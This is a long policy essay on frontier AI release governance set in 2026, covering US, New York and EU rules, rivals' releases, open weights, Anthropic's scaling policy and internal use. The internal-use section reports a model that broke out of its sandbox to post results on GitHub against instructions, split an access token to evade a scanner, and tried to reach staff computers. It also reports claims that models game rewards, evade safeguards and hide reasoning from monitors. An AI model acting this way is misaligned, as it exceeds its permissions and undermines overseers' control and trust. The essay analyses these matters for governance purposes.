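New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that amendments would bring it close to California's SB 53, and those amendments removed the prohibition. The amended law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

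The EU's AI Act grants the strongest powers of the three. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Californian threshold. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice explains in detail how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the act.

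Under the code, a developer should release a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, and must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model. The developer does not have to wait for approval, but the Commission can later require it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, so the Commission could not use them when Mythos appeared (Enterprise DNA, 2026).

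| Law | Models covered | Does internal use count? | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ training calculations, with most duties on developers earning over $500 million a year | Partly, through the framework and regular risk summaries | No; disclosure, incident reports and fines |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Much the same as in California | Partly, as in California | No; disclosure, incident reports and fines |
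| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose models, with the strictest rules presumed to apply above 10²⁵ calculations | Mainly as part of assessing a model that will go on the market | Not by withholding approval, but the Commission can order a restriction, withdrawal or recall |

The EU's power to recall a model works well for Fable, which runs on Anthropic's servers. It is almost useless for models whose weights have been published, because it begins only after release, which is too late for them.

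### Who should decide?

The administration prefers to let companies make most of these decisions themselves, an approach Trump has called "tremendous self-policing". Sacks lobbied against the stricter draft of the June order. He welcomed the 30-day limit because developers could comply without delaying a launch, and according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, he understood that the review would cover only models with a major jump in hacking ability. Companies know their models best and can act within hours. But Sacks also defended the June 12 order, arguing that Anthropic had put sales before safety. If companies can't be relied on to put safety first, they need an outside check before a launch, not only an emergency order after it.

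ControlAI, which campaigns for binding limits on the most powerful AI, has another reason to distrust companies to police themselves. *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached dangerous thresholds. The report came less than two weeks after OpenAI's first warning about Astra. The company may have moved the work elsewhere, but it did not need any outsider's agreement to make the change. A public regulator would at least need a public decision to abolish its inspectors.

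Officials who decide case by case can use secret intelligence and don't have to wait for Congress. Altman accepted the testing of GPT-5.6 but objected to officials choosing its users, writing on X, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers." That distinction is sensible, because officials can't determine from a test of what a model does whether a particular hospital or software company deserves access more than its competitor.

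Mowshowitz's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* is harsher. He wanted the government to do more than it had, but he thinks secret, improvised and political decisions about who gets a model are the worst way to do it. Developers can't prepare for standards they haven't seen, and officials may demand something impossible, such as a model with no jailbreaks. He also points out that the policy delays releases without slowing development, so the models available to the public fall further behind those the companies have.

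Government involvement in release decisions risks favouritism. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who fears that officials could use their say over partners against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk after it refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June 12 order. GPT-5.6 received similar treatment two weeks later, which suggests that hostility to Anthropic wasn't the whole explanation, but nobody can check this while the government keeps its reasons secret.

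A licensing body with published criteria would avoid much of this. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued shortly before the June 12 letter that government should be able to block a model if an outside assessment finds unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. OpenAI has called for mandatory testing by CAISI before release and argues that democratic governments should make these decisions. A draft Senate bill would let the federal government block unsafe models.

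Large developers may have mixed motives. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* notes that compulsory reviews would favour rich companies and could shut cheaper Chinese open models out of the American market. A high threshold for coverage would protect small developers but not a large newcomer about to cross it. Licensing could also be slow, and Anthropic's experience with its own thresholds suggests that a regulator would struggle to define them.

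The NSA could publish what level of ability triggers a review while keeping its hacking tasks secret, just as learner drivers know that they must be able to park and turn safely but not which streets the examiner will choose. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA now both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI companies for money, assess the models, with agencies keeping the final decision. It also calls for published criteria for trusted partners.

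This is the best of the three arrangements, provided that the body must decide within a fixed time, give reasons and face appeals in court. It would also need an emergency power to suspend a model for a few days if it learned of a serious fault, because a month of hearings would take too long. It would then have to justify any longer suspension before a judge.

### Does official approval excuse the developer?

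The administration says developers are responsible for what their products do. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, told developers whose products hack other people's websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." His vice chair, Scott Kupor, said the industry must make sure its releases are safe and properly vetted, while the government checks the industry's claims. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* adds that he pointed to existing product liability law.

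Official approval can still affect blame, because it affects what a developer had reason to believe. A driver whose car passed a brake inspection last week has a better excuse when the brakes fail than one who skipped the inspection. The driver loses that excuse after hearing the brakes grind on the way home. Similarly, a developer that saw 4 intrusions in 500 test runs and didn't report them to the examiners can't rely on their approval. A developer also can't use approval from a hacking review to excuse a different kind of harm.

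A developer deserves less blame for a harmful release if it disclosed everything and competent examiners found nothing wrong, since it had better evidence that the release was safe. Careless examiners may also deserve blame, but that doesn't reduce the developer's. Officials who choose the customers take on further responsibility. If they insist on a partner that the developer considered insecure, and that partner lets criminals gain access to the system, the officials deserve most of the blame for the leak.

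In American negligence cases, meeting an official standard usually counts as evidence of care but doesn't settle the question. For medical products, the effect of federal approval has depended on the statute. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred a patient's claims under state law. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a patient who lost an arm after an injection keep her damages from the drug company, although regulators had approved the drug's label.

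The voluntary schemes of 2026 contain no provision like the one that protected Medtronic, and they may worsen developers' legal position. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) warns that promises such as those in the September accord can shape what courts expect of a reasonable company, including one that never signed.

If Congress creates a licence, it will have to decide whether holding one protects a developer from lawsuits. It should be very reluctant to grant that protection. Governments are often immune from claims over how they use their discretion, as the county was in *Thompson v. County of Alameda*, so a victim who couldn't sue the developer might have nobody to sue.

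## Does it matter if a rival would release a similar model anyway?

Suppose a company has finished a model that could help criminals attack hospitals, and a rival will start selling an equally capable one next month. Waiting would protect hospitals for a month at most, and the company would lose customers, money for safety research and some of its influence over how governments regulate the industry. If the rival is less careful, those customers would also end up with a model with weaker safeguards. Releasing the model now may therefore seem better than waiting.

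Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies similar reasoning to developing models as well as releasing them. The version that took effect on February 24 dropped the company's promise to meet its strictest safety standards whatever other developers do. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

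The argument combines a factual claim with a moral one, and either could be true without the other. The factual claim is that the release has little marginal risk, meaning it adds little to the risk that exists or would exist without it. The moral claim is that a developer who adds little risk deserves little blame for what its model does.

### How much harm does waiting prevent?

The answer depends on how soon the rival will release its model and how certain that is. Suppose a model would cause $10 million of damage a month for a year, after which defenders will have repaired the flaws it exploits, and a second, similar model would add no further damage. If no rival releases one, holding the model back for the year prevents $120 million in damage. If a rival is certain to release after five months, holding back prevents $50 million. If there is an 80% chance that the rival releases then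 and a 20% chance that it never does, holding back prevents 0.8 × $50 million + 0.2 × $120 million, or $64 million on average, which is still more than half of the $120 million.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached outside users roughly five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Assuming that a second model adds no risk also favors the developer, because models have different weaknesses and a criminal whose request one model refuses can try the other.

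The rival's plans may also depend on the developer's. A competitor may launch early because it is losing customers, or train its own model on the released model's outputs. If two companies would each wait as long as the other did, but each expects the other to release, both will release, and each can then say that its prediction was right. A company that argues its rival would release anyway should therefore explain what the rival would do if the company announced that it was waiting.

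### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the moral claim in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", later published in Polish as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003). In one of his examples, a scientist takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist thinks it would be better if nobody did this research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that a hired killer could say the same. Most people would not take that defence seriously, but anyone who judges actions by their consequences will find it hard to refute.

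Glover first considers cases where each person makes a small difference. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are having lunch, and each steals one villager's plate of 100 beans. The following week they have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. No villager notices the loss of one bean, so every bandit believes he has harmed nobody, but the villagers have lost the same lunches as before. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, people are responsible for their share of it, even if nobody could notice that share on its own. He calls this the principle of divisibility.

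Some of the harm from AI builds up in this way. If five companies' models each make fraud somewhat easier, none can treat its own contribution as zero. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019), a set of teaching notes on Glover, records a student's objection that a person's share of a harm may be too small to make their conduct wrong, as with each Los Angeles resident's contribution to the smog. The objection is weaker for frontier developers, because there are few of them and each one's share is large.

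The principle doesn't settle cases with a sharp threshold. An extra vote for a candidate who is already winning by thousands doesn't change who wins. Likewise, if one open-weight release would let anyone make a certain weapon, a second might add nothing. According to Glover, asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help much either. Once the question includes every relevant fact, it becomes "what if everyone did this when somebody else would do it anyway?", and the answer is again that it would make no difference.

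Glover thinks it is more promising to look at side effects. A scientist who refuses a weapons job can do something useful instead, makes such work a little less respectable, and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover also describes spirals, in which each person's choice affects what others do next, as when people sell a currency and others lose confidence and sell too. A release can start a spiral if it leads competitors to shorten their own testing, and a refusal can start one in the other direction. A leading AI company's decision to hold back is also much more visible than an unknown chemist's refusal, because it makes news around the world.

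A company that releases while its competitors wait may also be acting unfairly. Glover rejects the fairness argument for voting because staying at home doesn't make voting harder for anyone else. He accepts it for people pushing a car uphill, because a person who stops pushing leaves the others with more work. A company that releases early is like the person who stops pushing, because it takes customers from the companies that waited.

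Glover does not think side effects always outweigh other considerations. A scientist with a large family, no influence and no other prospect of work might do more good than harm by taking the job. A company could be in a similar position if its only rival were certain to release a model with weaker safeguards and nobody would follow the company's example.

### Replaceable people still take part

Many people would say that the scientist should refuse even then. Glover discusses a principle he takes from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, that a decent person may be unable to keep a lie out of the world but can refuse to help bring it in. Glover is wary of this because other people may suffer when someone refuses to do wrong. He cites Bernard Williams's story of a traveller who arrives as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. If the traveller shoots one, the soldiers will free the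 rest. Someone who refuses only because he wants a clear conscience seems to care too much about himself.

In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), the legal philosopher John Gardner gives a reply to the scientist that doesn't depend on moral purity. He considers an arms dealer who says that others would have made the same sales. The dealer is counting only the total number of weapons sold, which may be unchanged. But he has still made sales of his own, and he has to justify them. The sales he prevented, which someone else would have had to justify, might provide a justification for his own, but they don't cancel them.

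Gardner thinks they do so only if the dealer sold weapons to keep other dealers from selling them. Hardly any arms dealers do that. Most sell for the money and think of their competitors only when somebody objects.

A company that releases a model to make money, and mentions its rival only when challenged, is in the same position as the dealer. A company has a better defence if it releases a well-protected model to draw users away from a dangerous one. It should be able to show that this plan affected what it did, for example by pointing to customers it expected to win from the rival, or to a launch it postponed when the rival postponed its own.

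A company's motives don't change how much damage a release does. If a greedy company's launch really keeps a worse model off the market, the public is better off, and an adviser who cared only about the public should recommend it. This is a good reason to decide whether a release should go ahead based on its effects, and to consider the company's motives when judging how much blame or credit its managers deserve.

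A company that releases a model helps cause the harm done with it, even if a rival would have released a similar one. If criminals use the company's model to attack a hospital, that model is a cause of the attack, and the rival's unreleased model is not. Gardner similarly argues that someone who lends tools to a burglar has helped him if he uses them, even if he might have got in without them. Even if the hospital would probably have suffered anyway, the company still owes it an explanation, and perhaps compensation.

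### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can disagree in good faith about whether a model is dangerous, and the most optimistic of them then decides for everyone by releasing it. *The Unilateralist’s Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) gives the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

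Suppose N developers each have a similar model whose release would do more harm than good. Each independently judges whether its model is safe, with a probability p of wrongly concluding that it is. The chance that all of them hold back is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one releases is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 0.1, each developer is right 90% of the time, but the chance that at least one releases a harmful model is about 41% with five developers and 65% with ten. This is true even if none of them is greedy or biased. Averaging their estimates would cancel out many of the errors, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate. Commercial pressure increases the risk by raising p.

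In the version that Bostrom and his co-authors use, each developer's estimate equals the true value of the release plus a random error. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single developer has about a 16% chance of wrongly estimating that the value is positive. With four developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%.

Real developers' errors are correlated, because they use many of the same tests, hire the same contractors and train models that may recognise a test in similar ways. If they all made exactly the same errors, they would either all hold back or all release, and the chance of a harmful release would be 10% however many developers there were. The table compares independent errors with identical ones for p = 0.1.

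| Number of developers | At least one releases, independent errors | At least one releases, identical errors | A developer that releases by mistake would have been joined by another, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% | 34% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 61% |

When developers make the same errors, a harmful release is less likely, but their agreement that a model is safe is less reassuring. If each of five developers has a 1 in 10 chance of wrongly calling a model safe, the chance that all five do so is 1 in 100,000 when their errors are independent and 1 in 10 when they all make the same errors.

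In the last column, when one of five independent developers releases a harmful model by mistake, there is only about a one-in-three chance that another would have made the same mistake. The first developer's belief that a rival would have released a similar model anyway is therefore probably false. If all five make identical errors, the belief is always true, but they have all missed the same danger, so a new test would be much more useful than another company's opinion.

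### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity and describe three ways to follow it. Under this principle, people who could each act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias towards acting.

The simplest response is for developers to share evidence and talk to each other. If one developer has seen its model break out of a sandbox, the others should know before they release theirs. But some information is dangerous to share, and companies don't like giving competitors their test results. People may also still disagree after seeing the same facts.

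Developers can also correct their own judgement without talking to anyone. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than the item seems to be worth, because the highest bidder has probably overestimated it. Similarly, a developer should ask how good the release would look if every other developer had decided against it. If possible releases are as likely to be good as bad, and errors in estimating their value are as large as the real differences between them, two developers should each release only when the estimated benefit is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four developers, the threshold is 1 standard deviation.

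A developer that sees several competitors holding back similar models should demand stronger evidence before it releases its own, though nobody can measure a model's benefits precisely enough to say how much stronger.

The third way is for everyone to accept one decision-maker's choice, even if they privately disagree with it. Letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, but it would give a great deal of power to someone who might be foolish. The authors prefer existing laws and institutions. For AI, this could mean a regulator or an industry body with the power to block a release.

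*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that conformity can suppress valuable initiatives. It cites a concession in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) that history does not clearly support the principle. This is a fair objection to conformity as a general habit, since whistleblowers and unpopular scientists often act alone. The principle is more convincing when a mistake would be very harmful and irreversible, so it applies more strongly to a company that publishes a dangerous model than to an employee who reveals a dangerous flaw, even though both act alone.

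### Open-weight release

Open-weight release is the clearest case of one developer deciding for everybody. If four companies keep a capability behind filters and a fifth publishes the weights of a model that has it, the filters no longer stop anyone who can run that model, and none of the five companies can undo the release.

Publishing weights also has large benefits. Researchers can examine and alter the model in ways they can't when it runs only on a company's servers. Hospitals can use it without sending patient records to another firm. Open-weight models keep working when a closed model refuses to help, as Hugging Face found in July, or becomes unavailable overnight, as Fable 5 did in June.

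In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Releasing an open-weight model can still add risk when people already have access to a better closed one, because the closed model comes with filters, monitoring and a company that can ban users. The added risk depends on what people can already do without those safeguards, using older open-weight models or tricks that get past the filters.

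The gap also limits what closed developers can achieve by restricting a model. If open-weight developers catch up after six months and publish everything they build, the restriction gives defenders about six months to prepare.

Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it rightly compared them with open-weight models that were already available. Its researchers retrained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained copy still did not reach OpenAI's High threshold, and in biology it added only a little to what existing open-weight models could do. Testing a retrained copy is much more informative than testing the version with its refusals intact, because anyone who downloads the weights can retrain them too.

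Comparing each model only with previous ones, however, lets danger build up in small steps. If every release is 10% more dangerous than the last, each developer can honestly say that it has added little, but after ten releases the danger has grown to about 2.6 times its original level. A developer should therefore also set an absolute limit, as OpenAI did with its High threshold, and refuse to publish a model above it even if a slightly weaker one is already available.

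Below that limit, it would be sensible for a company to offer a new capability through its own servers first and publish the weights some months later. Developers could then see how people misuse the model while they can still correct it. A company that can't afford servers for millions of users would need a partner to host its model.

### What Anthropic promises about competitors

Anthropic has written its argument about rivals into its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The July 8, 2026 version contains three commitments that depend on what competitors do. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could dramatically speed up AI research.

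| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will have one soon | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it can, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until it does |
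| A competitor has a much better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and one of them is careless. Anthropic then has no duty to delay, even if all its other competitors are careful. Suppose it has five competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of proving that its models are safe. The chance that all five do so is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Anthropic could still choose to delay under the policy, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but its managers would have to decide when commercial pressure was greatest.

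If Anthropic judges that systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies going ahead partly because its models add little to that risk, its Risk Report must also say so and compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors. The report must explain how much that comparison affected the decision, what benefits come from continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Publishing this makes it harder for the company to call its models safe when they are only safer than its competitors' models.

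When this reasoning "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can't approve the report alone. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. This gives the Trust something close to a veto, which it otherwise doesn't have.

The rule would be stronger if it covered every report that relies on marginal risk. As written, relying on it "partly" triggers only the extra disclosure, so someone has to decide when partial reliance becomes a major role. The policy leaves judgement calls about interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people whose authority the rule limits. The Trust could ask to make that decision itself.

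### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the new policy, gave a fuller defence of it in February. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and he said he had never meant them to make one company pause while others went ahead. Early proposals included an escape clause that let a company continue if others were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else. The company was then supposed to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

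Karnofsky argued that the old promise had begun to distort Anthropic's judgement. The company might have to stop for years if staff concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so staff were under enormous pressure to conclude that the model hadn't. He did not think they had made unreasonable decisions, but he had felt the pressure himself.

He also doubted that a lone pause would warn others effectively. For a long period, a developer may no longer be able to show that its models are safe, but also be unable to convince others that they are dangerous. Stopping during that period could make Anthropic look foolish and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff. He thought some companies close behind would see a pause as an opportunity. He accepted that pausing alone might one day be right, but thought nobody could describe the circumstances well enough in advance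 to promise it.

Critics replied that many people had understood the old policy as a promise. One said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that it was binding. They argued that if a company can drop a commitment when it becomes hard to keep, the commitment was only a statement of intent. Others objected that Anthropic treats the lack of political support for a slowdown as outside its control, although its leaders influence that support. They wanted the company to say loudly that a pause is possible and desirable. Some also pointed out that Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, stands to gain financially from the company's success.

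Karnofsky is right that a promise nobody intends to keep is worse than an honest policy, and that fear of the consequences can corrupt a risk assessment. But the critics' point about trust matters for the argument about rivals, because each developer's willingness to hold back depends on what it expects the others to do. When a company known for caution withdraws its promise, the others have less reason to keep theirs. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that, on balance, honesty about constraints is better. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, which would be the kind of spiral Glover described.

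### Slowing down together

If each developer would hold back as long as the others did, they all have a reason to make an agreement to do so. Anthropic's policy recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is good enough, and that countries use similar standards. Karnofsky said he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked like a real alternative.

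Leaders of two competing companies have expressed some support for a slower pace. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that slowing down somewhat would help society prepare but would require coordination. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer this too. Campaigners want much stronger measures. In October 2025, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities) until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. ControlAI also campaigns for binding limits.

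The main objection is that China might not slow down. Amodei said in Davos that an agreement with geopolitical rivals would be very hard to enforce, so he proposed that advanced chips no longer be sold to China. He said the race would then be mainly between companies such as his and Hassabis's, and he was confident that the two of them could work something out. Chinese developers, who lead in open-weight models, may not fall behind so easily.

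The objection is strongest against a long pause. If American developers are six months ahead of their rivals and pause together for three, they will still be three months ahead, as long as the rivals continue at the same speed. The rivals might slow down, since some of them learn from the outputs of American models and would have no new outputs to learn from. A pause longer than the lead would need China's agreement and a way for each side to check that the other was complying. American companies would also need their government's permission, because competition law restricts agreements between competitors to delay their products.

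If an agreement needs everyone's signature, any one party can block it, which is the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and his co-authors compare this to the Norse myth in which the god Baldr could return from the dead only if everything in the world wept for him, and one giantess refused. If five developers must all sign a worthwhile agreement and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, it fails 41% of the time. The agreement would be more likely to succeed if it took effect once developers with most of the world's AI computing power had joined, and set stricter limits once the rest had joined.

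## Is a model safer if only its developer uses it?

Developers that agreed to delay releasing their models could still use them internally. Their engineers would keep writing software with them, including some for building the next generation of models. Using a model internally is also a release decision, because it gives the model access to real systems. Restricting a model to internal use makes it much harder for criminals to use, but does little to stop it from causing harm on its own initiative.

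### What a model can reach inside the company

An agent working for its own developer may see the code that trains new models, internal messages and passwords to research computers, while a customer's agent might see one firm's files. By June 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of Anthropic's internal code, according to Transformer, and OpenAI had increased the share of its computing power devoted to AI coding a hundredfold in six months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers were each producing about eight times as much code as before, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

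A faulty model could affect its successors. Suppose researchers ask a model to compare two ways of training the next one, and it leaves out the runs in which the second method produced a more honest model. The researchers choose the first method and see no sign of a problem. If they notice one in the new model months later, they may not know what caused it.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains why testing a model before its public launch doesn't address the risks of internal use. Cars are crash-tested and toys are checked for choking hazards before they are sold because these products mainly endanger the people who buy them. An AI model can harm outsiders before anyone has bought it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared that attack to a new aeroplane falling on people during a test flight.

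| Danger | What changes if only the developer uses the model |
|---|---|
| Criminals use it for attacks | Much less likely, unless somebody steals the weights or gets an employee's login |
| An employee misuses it | Still possible, and some staff have versions without refusals |
| The model goes beyond its task | Still possible, with more valuable systems in reach |
| The model sabotages research on its successors | Still possible, because this research happens inside the company |
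| A fault goes unnoticed | More likely, because fewer people are looking |

### OpenAI's suspension of a long-running model

On July 20, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had suspended its staff's use of a model trained to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be one unit apart.

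In one exercise, the model took on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post its results only on OpenAI's internal messaging system, but the contest's rules said to submit them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then submitted its results on GitHub. The leaked method was harmless, but OpenAI could not undo the leak. It quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing.

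In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner recognised an access token and blocked the attempt, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later. It wrote that it was doing this to get round the scanner.

Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence and can pause the model. It also turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier work, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct. OpenAI rated everything the safeguards missed as minor, although in one case the model had tried, without a good reason, to get into other employees' computers. OpenAI then restored limited access, and said several weeks later that it had seen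 no serious evasion since.

When the monitor pauses a session, the employee who started the task decides whether to continue, and usually wants the task finished. For serious alerts, someone with no stake in the result should decide.

### What the companies check before internal use

OpenAI now reviews a safety case before a model moves from research to internal deployment. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before staff could use Mythos Preview widely. Its Risk Reports also cover the company's own use of its models.

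The evidence behind such checks can be thin. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. By then its models had reached top scores on most of its tests of independent work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show that the model couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. In its original review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. The employees knew the work well, but a survey of 16 people who use a model every day and work for its maker is weak evidence for a claim about catastrophe.

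Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, was 186 pages long. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* praises the company for revealing problems it did not have to disclose. But METR, which also read the private version and other internal data, concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

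Some developers may lack even basic protections. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written with leading scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, as saying that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed".

### What employees told Axios

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful models. The article cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

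The sources blamed two developments. As models become more capable, they get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safeguards. Models are also showing less of their reasoning, and some of the most advanced have hidden it entirely or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

People inside and outside the two companies are therefore debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use instead of releasing them. Some want to stop training new models altogether. Others think the problem has a technical solution that nobody has found yet. Researchers and other employees told Axios they feared that executives would put profits before safety.

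An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company's responsibility begins in training and includes how it uses its own models. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to give more time to security work, and said it might slow down or hold back again even if doing so hurt the company.

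The sources were anonymous, and two dozen people are too few to show how common their view is at companies with thousands of employees. But they know things that outsiders don't, and OpenAI's account of its long-running model supports part of what they said. What they said about hidden reasoning also counts against keeping the models internal. If monitors can't tell what a model is planning, they can't protect the company's research systems any better than they could protect customers.

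### How far ahead are the internal models?

The best public measurement comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Its researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, computing records and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI, which combines many test results into one score.

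凤凰网's Chinese-language article *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) gives scores for three models. An unreleased model that METR calls Model 4 scored 178.6. Claude Opus 5.5, which anyone can buy, scored 174.5, and Mythos 5.1 scored 172.5. Model 4 led Opus 5.5 by 4.1 points, about twice the gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used METR's chart to calculate how far Anthropic's best internal model was ahead of its best public one on each day from late February to late September. The average lead was about 5 points, or 5.4 if the calculation allows for the period in June when Fable 5 was unavailable. The chart dates an internal model from the day most employees could use it, so a smaller team with earlier access may have been further ahead.

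It is hard to say what 5 points mean in practice, but the delay is easier to understand. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 15 weeks before Fable 5, the first model of that class on general sale, was released on June 9.

METR also estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes around 80% of this acceleration to the use of AI, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this figure is very uncertain. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated that as very weak evidence because the employees gave quick answers in informal polls, and individual speedups don't show how much faster the whole company works.

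The acceleration is visible even without the newest unreleased models. An earlier estimate in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 left them out and still came to 1.7, well inside METR's range. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, therefore goes too far when he argues that only people who count the internal models can see it. His point about computing power is more important for the gap. He roughly estimates that AI companies run their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as an ordinary user, so they could do far more even with an identical model.

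The study has serious limits. It covers one company, and the index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on harder work. Anthropic could also remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic also refused a few of METR's requests for data.

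Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing exactly what drives the speedup could help others go faster and make the risks worse. That is a good reason to withhold the details from competitors, but not from a regulator bound to secrecy.

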